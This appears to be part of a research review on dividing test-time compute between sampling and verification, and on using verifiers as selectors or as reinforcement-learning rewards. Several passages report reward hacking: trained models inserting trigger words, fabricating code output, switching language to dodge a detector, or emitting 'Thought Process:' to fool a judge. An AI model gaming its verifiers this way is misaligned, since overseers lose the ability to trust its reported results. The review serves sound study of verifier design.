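A system can also score every candidate using little compute, then use the scores to choose which ones get a more demanding check. Suppose it generates 100 candidates at 1 unit of compute each, scores them all at 0.02 each, and gives only the top five a written check at 1.5 each. The total is 109.5 units, compared with 250 if every candidate gets a written check. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) points out that any fixed pair of numbers, such as 100 and five, uses too much compute on easy prompts and searches too little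 on hard ones. Checking less can even improve accuracy. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), a method that chose which intermediate steps to check solved 51.8% of the MATH subset with 54 verifier calls, while checking everything solved 45.0% with 64 calls.

### Planning from a small labelled sample

Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, replaces rules of thumb with measurement. It starts from a pilot, a set of example tasks with typically 8 to 64 candidates each, for which someone knows which candidates are correct and how the verifier judged them. SPLIT uses the pilot to estimate

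- how the generator's success rate varies between tasks,
- how often different generators fail on the same tasks,
- how often the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers, and how strongly repeated calls agree.

It puts these estimates into the success formula, predicts the result of every allowed plan, and picks the best one that fits the budget. A plan sets the generators, the number of candidates from each, and the number of checks or the acceptance threshold.

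The study used published data from seven benchmarks, covering 26 models and 175 software agents. In the allocation tests, Iyengar fitted SPLIT on half the tasks and applied its plans to the other half. The table shows how many points each rule fell short of the best plan in hindsight, averaged over budgets. The exponent rule is Iyengar's adaptation of the split that Singhi and colleagues found.

| Rule | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, real tests | MATH subset, judges | GPQA, judges |
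|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Exponent rule | 11.95 | – | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Most accurate model for its cost | 19.81 | 3.74 | – | – |
| One judge call per candidate | – | – | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per candidate | – | – | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Across all the tests, SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best plan, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points on at least one test. Some of the largest losses could easily be avoided by switching to a smaller model, though. The first two fixed rules lost about 12 points on MATH because small budgets didn't cover even one answer from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so they submitted nothing. With a budget of 4 units, where an answer from the 8-billion-parameter model used 1 unit and a check used 0.25, SPLIT produced three checked answers and solved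 36% of the problems.

The SWE-bench Verified results are a more realistic test. On average over budgets of one to 16 attempts, using no verifier lost 3.6 points and the fixed threshold of 0.5 lost 2.6. With a single attempt, the fixed threshold cut success from 32.5% to 25.1%. SPLIT lost 0.3 points on average when it accounted for the judge being more lenient on easy bugs, 2.4 when it assumed the same error rates on every bug, and 0.6 when it chose between these two versions automatically.

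Overlapping failures also reduce the benefit of dividing a budget between generators. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, a small Google model, tend to fail on the same MATH problems. If their failures had been independent, mixing them would have added 5 points. SPLIT predicted a gain of 2.4 points, and the measured gain was 1.6.

SPLIT was much better at choosing plans than at predicting their success rates. On MATH, its largest prediction error across plans averaged 11 points, but the plans it chose were only half a point below the best. This is possible because most of the error was common to all the plans and so didn't change their ranking.

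A simple power-law curve fitted to the pilot data predicted coverage slightly better than SPLIT did. It also predicted best-of-n results on SWE-bench Verified better, with an average error of 1.6 points compared with SPLIT's 3.3. SPLIT was clearly better for accept-or-reject verifiers that accept some wrong answers, because the power law keeps predicting growth after the success rate has stopped rising. With a simulated verifier of this kind and up to 8,192 candidates, SPLIT was off by 1.9 points and the power law by 7.6. With real test suites, SPLIT's advantage was only about half a point.

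The pilot has to resemble the work that follows. When Iyengar used a small pilot of the oldest agents to forecast the results of the whole pool, every method predicted far too little success, because later agents were much stronger. The comparisons also leave out the work of generating and labelling the pilot. This omission matters a great deal for someone with a single hard question, but little for a company that runs the same kind of task every day.

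Prices can also change the best way to divide the budget. On CodeContests, always using the strongest model was the best rule when all models cost the same per token, beating SPLIT by half a point. It lost about 0.9 points when price rose nearly in line with model size.

### Stopping at the first acceptance

With an accept-or-reject verifier, a system can use less of its budget by stopping as soon as a candidate passes, since a later accepted candidate is no more likely to be right than the first. In Iyengar's simulations with the CodeContests public tests, stopping early gave about the same success as the full plan and used 5% to 25% less of the budget.

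The savings can then go to tasks that still have no accepted candidate. With a shared budget, stopping early and choosing the next task and generator after each verdict raised success by an average of 0.56 points over the fixed plan. This roughly matched the best fixed plan in hindsight. About two thirds of the gain came from early stopping alone. The gain is small partly because none of the generators ever solved most of the tasks.

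Moving the saved samples to unsolved tasks is safe here because wrong programs rarely pass these public tests. It would be riskier with a weaker test suite, because the extra samples would go mainly to hard tasks, where Stroebl and colleagues found that an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. A system that also has both low-compute and high-compute verifiers can choose after every result whether to sample again, check more carefully or stop, which is how *CoBa* (2026) sets up the problem.

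If the only available verifier is very weak, neither more candidates nor more checks may be a good use of the budget. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) used the computation for training instead. For each hard programming problem, one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote simpler related problems with tests, and another copy learned by solving them. This raised the share of correct programs by 35 percentage points without a verifier for the original problem. It barely helped on problems that the model had solved at most 10% of the time, where a strong verifier could still pick out the rare correct program from ordinary samples. Each problem also needs its own training run, so the method suits only problems that are worth a large budget.

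## Is a verifier worth more as a selector or as a training signal?

A selector leaves the generator unchanged, so every new question needs its own candidates and checks. If the verdicts are used for training instead, the checks run only during training, and every later answer can benefit, even when the generator writes only one answer per question. Verification is also easier in training because developers can prepare answer keys or tests for the training questions, while a selector has to judge answers to questions that may have neither.

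### Moving verdicts into the generator

The simplest method fine-tunes the generator on those of its own answers that the verifier accepts. If the retrained model reproduced those answers in the same proportions, its single-answer accuracy would equal the precision ceiling. With a true-positive rate (TPR) of 0.9 and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1, one round would raise accuracy on a question from 20% to 69%.

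The benefit of a second round depends on the kind of error the verifier makes. If it errs at random, it judges the new candidates independently, so acceptance again multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by nine, and accuracy reaches 95%. If it accepts the same tenth of wrong answers every time, the first round has already removed everything it would reject, and accuracy stays at 69%.

Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected answers. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the generator writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer gets an advantage:

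advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

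### The same damaged grader in both roles

Hou used the damaged graders from the selection experiment as training rewards for the same 1-billion-parameter model. Training ran for 80 steps, each using eight answers to each of 32 GSM8K questions. An intact grader then marked one answer to each of 1,319 test questions. Before training, the model scored 18.3%. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two runs.

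| Verifier | Accuracy after training | Gain kept in training | Gain kept in selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grader | 44.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 42.1%, 45.9% | 91%, 106% | 57% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | – | 61%, 83% | 14% |
| Format check only | 26.0%, 22.5% | 30%, 16% | about 1% |

(The training figures for 30% flips come from step 60 and a separate set of validation questions, because a technical failure interrupted the final test.)

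Flipped verdicts hurt training much less than selection, but that does not make training the better use of the grader. Best-of-32 with 10% flips got 53% of its questions right, more than either trained model, though on a different set of questions and with 32 answers to each. The training run generated 20,480 answers. Updating the model takes very roughly three times as much arithmetic as generating the answers, so the whole run used about as much compute as best-of-32 on 2,600 questions.

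The percentages are also rough. Hou ran the exact grader only once, so the 100% that the other results are measured against is uncertain, and the two runs with 10% flips differ by almost 4 points. Hou also used a small model and an easy benchmark.

The format check raised accuracy even though it ignored whether answers were correct, so part of the gain from training may not depend on good verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* describes a more extreme case, in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 500-problem MATH subset by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A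 study that trains on noisy verdicts therefore needs a comparison run with uninformative ones.

### Why random flips do limited damage

Let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let ε be the chance that a verdict is flipped. The average reward is then

(1 − ε)·r + ε·(1 − r) = (1 − 2ε)·r + ε

With ε = 0.1, correct answers receive 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1. Correct answers still score higher, but the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.8. Subtracting the group average removes the added ε.

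Hou argues that dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 − 2ε just as exactly. That goes too far, because the flips also add to the standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the average difference in advantage between correct and wrong answers as

(TPR − FPR) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. For a question that the generator gets right 20% of the time, the difference is 1/0.40 = 2.5 with perfect verdicts and 0.8/0.44 = 1.8 with 10% flips. The signal is more than a quarter weaker after normalisation. Adam, the optimiser Hou used, divides each update by the typical size of recent ones, which offsets much of a uniform reduction but not the added randomness. The remaining cost is mostly slower learning, which is hard to see in a run that is already levelling off.

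Training also averages over thousands of verdicts, so random errors largely cancel, whereas in selection a single false acceptance can become the submitted answer.

The effect of flipped verdicts also depends on whether they are flipped by group or individually. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on MBPP programming problems. When they flipped all the verdicts in a group together, the average score stayed within 1 point of clean training at flip rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so the average update still points the right way as long as fewer than half the groups are flipped. Flipping the verdicts on 10% of answers individually, which scrambles the order within a group, lowered the score by 2 to 4 points. These differences are uncertain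 because the test had only 90 problems and most settings had few runs.

### A difference matters instead of a ratio

Rad and colleagues also allow the two error rates to differ. If w is the share of wrong answers and η the learning rate, their model of GRPO gives

rate of change of w = −η × (TPR − FPR)/σ × w²(1 − w)²

When the verifier's true-positive rate is higher than its false-positive rate, training eventually eliminates wrong answers, however small the difference. When the rates are equal, training drifts, and when the false-positive rate is higher, accuracy collapses. The ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate limits the precision of selection, but training has no such limit in this model, because each update starts from a better generator and gets new, independent verdicts.

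A verifier can therefore be poor for selection and reasonable for training. In the earlier comparison, acceptance by a language-model judge multiplied the odds of correctness by 2.5, while acceptance by the reward model AceMath-7B-RM multiplied them by 30, which is 12 times as much. However, the reward model's error rates come from a separate test with artificially corrupted wrong answers. The two verifiers' values of TPR − FPR are much closer, at 0.50 for the judge and 0.59 for the reward model. At 20% accuracy, the formula makes the reward model's training signal only about 1.7 times as strong as the judge's.

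TPR − FPR does not fully predict training results in practice. Rad and colleagues did confirm the predicted boundary by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with artificial verifier errors. But with TPR − FPR fixed at 0.3, *Checking the Checkers* reports a result of 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% for clean verdicts. It also reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning.

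### Errors the generator can learn to exploit

The theory above assumes that the verifier's error rates don't depend on what the generator writes. But a real verifier may always accept answers with a particular feature, and training can make that feature common. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, starting with an exact grader and adding one systematic error at a time.

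In one test, the verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen trigger word. *Checking the Checkers* reports that training with this verifier gave 64.3% accuracy when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training. With "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then mostly did the sum properly. With "python", it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether answers containing the trigger were better or worse than average to begin with. Common triggers that went with bad answers caused collapse, while rare ones usually disappeared before spreading.

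The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome of training poorly. When the verifier accepted answers close to the correct number, whether above or below it, training leveled off early. Accepting near misses on only one side reduced the verifier's errors but gave worse results, because it trained the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Systematic false rejections did less harm because the model could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Training was slower in both cases but still worked. Using the exact grader on one step in ten kept most runs from levelling off, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step.

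Selection has no such feedback. If one answer in 10,000 contains a trigger, the proportion stays the same however many questions the system answers. An error can also limit selection but hardly affect training. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which weak MBPP tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems unchanged, because the model did not learn to produce more of the wrong programs that passed. Stroebl and colleagues found that similar gaps in tests put a firm limit on selection.

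Language-model judges are easier to exploit because short phrases can fool them. In one training run listed in the same review, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted.

### Optimistic and pessimistic verifiers

Most training studies use a test suite or an answer key as the standard of correctness. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can calculate the true quality of an explanation exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The model has to explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, the program can find every smallest set of features that guarantees the decision, then score the explanation for missing and irrelevant features.

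The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with either this exact reward or a degraded version of it. The table shows the true reward on new sets of rules after training, compared with 0.731 before.

| Training verifier | True reward after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Exact, but with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 |
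| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Ignores irrelevant features (recall) | 0.692 |
| Ignores irrelevant features (sufficiency) | 0.667, 0.639 |

The last two verifiers are optimistic, meaning they score explanations too highly on average. The recall version rewards citing the features that matter, and the sufficiency version rewards any set of features that guarantees the decision. Neither penalises extra features, so the model learned to cite nearly every feature. In the first sufficiency run, the proxy reward ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, because nearly every answer already had the right decision.

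Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that pessimistic verifiers, including the noisy ones, only dilute learning. This understates the harm from the two higher noise levels, which left the model worse than before training and about as bad as the optimistic verifiers did. Random errors on 15% of features change about 80% of explanations, so the noise was heavier than it sounds. Optimistic verifiers did more damage, 2.3 times as much, only after adjusting for how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and how many steps gave any signal.

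A second implementation supports the direction of this result more than its size. The sufficiency verifier did harm in all ten repeat runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 rather than the original 0.22. Estimates of how much worse optimistic verifiers are ranged from no difference to a factor of ten.

### Verdicts or expert solutions

A generator can also be trained without verdicts, by imitating good solutions. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compare the two approaches mathematically. One learner gets n correct solutions from an expert whose behaviour is not too far from the generator's. The other gets n of the generator's own attempts, each with a reward that is higher the sooner it reaches the right answer within a budget of H tokens (pieces of text).

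Up to constants and logarithms, they prove that imitation can fall short of the best such expert by at least H/√n, while a method that learns from rewards falls short by at most H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the first shortfall grows as √H and the second stays constant.

The proof assumes that the generator's solutions vary widely in how quickly they succeed, which makes them hard to imitate, and that a fair share of its attempts do clearly better than its average, which gives reward-based training better attempts to reinforce. Fine-tuning on accepted answers counts as imitation here, because the training data contains only successes and doesn't distinguish efficient ones from wasteful ones. The theorem therefore supports training on verdicts for both good and bad attempts over using verdicts only to filter the training data.

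The experiments support the theorem, but they do not show that training beats selection. Setlur and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on an artificial task of finding a hidden sequence. On MATH, they instead used a trained verifier for best-of-n selection, which needed about an eighth of the test-time tokens to match a model fine-tuned on search traces. The fine-tuned model was about 2 points ahead on problems where solutions varied least, and best-of-n was almost 5 points ahead where they varied most.

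### What training leaves for a selector

Training raises single-answer accuracy but can reduce coverage. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them with many. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-answer accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered coverage with 256 attempts.

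Yue and colleagues found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that one base model solved, so lucky guesses do not explain the base models' coverage. For each of six training algorithms, the trained model's single-answer accuracy was more than 40 points below the base model's coverage with 256 attempts. This gap is the most a perfect selector could add by choosing among the base model's attempts instead of using the trained model's single answer.

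This is probably because training reinforces only what the generator samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the generator learns nothing from the problems it never solves, which are the ones where it most needs to improve. Hou's model, for example, was right 0.08% of the time when its prompt contained no worked examples, so over 99% of groups of eight answers would have had no correct one. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions did widen coverage, since those solutions can contain methods the generator would not have found.

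Later studies disagree about whether the limit is fundamental. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also finds that current training mostly preserves coverage instead of extending it. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that coverage narrows early in training and can widen again if training continues. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a base model solved none of the harder visual mazes with 512 attempts, while the trained version solved about 10% of those that had two turns.

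*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation for such gains. If a solution has 20 steps and the generator gets each step right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the generator succeeds 12% of the time, without having learned any new kind of step.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that, in the same run, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but stopped solving others. The first finding is weaker than it sounds, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, and might succeed in the next 256 without any training. A second experiment is more convincing, because when the researchers updated the model only on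 the hardest problems, its overall coverage with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The loss of coverage therefore seems to depend at least partly on how developers train the model.

Higher coverage helps a selector only if the verifier is good enough to pick out the correct answers. Suppose a base model solves each problem in one half of a set on 30% of attempts and each problem in the other half on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.5%.

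| | One answer | 128 answers, perfect verifier | Unlimited answers, TPR 0.9, FPR 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 96% | 47% |
| After training | 45% | 74% | 52% |

The base model is the better generator if the verifier is perfect and the system draws many answers. With the imperfect verifier, the trained model stays ahead however many answers the system draws, because on most of the additional problems the base model can solve, wrong answers that pass the verifier outnumber correct ones.
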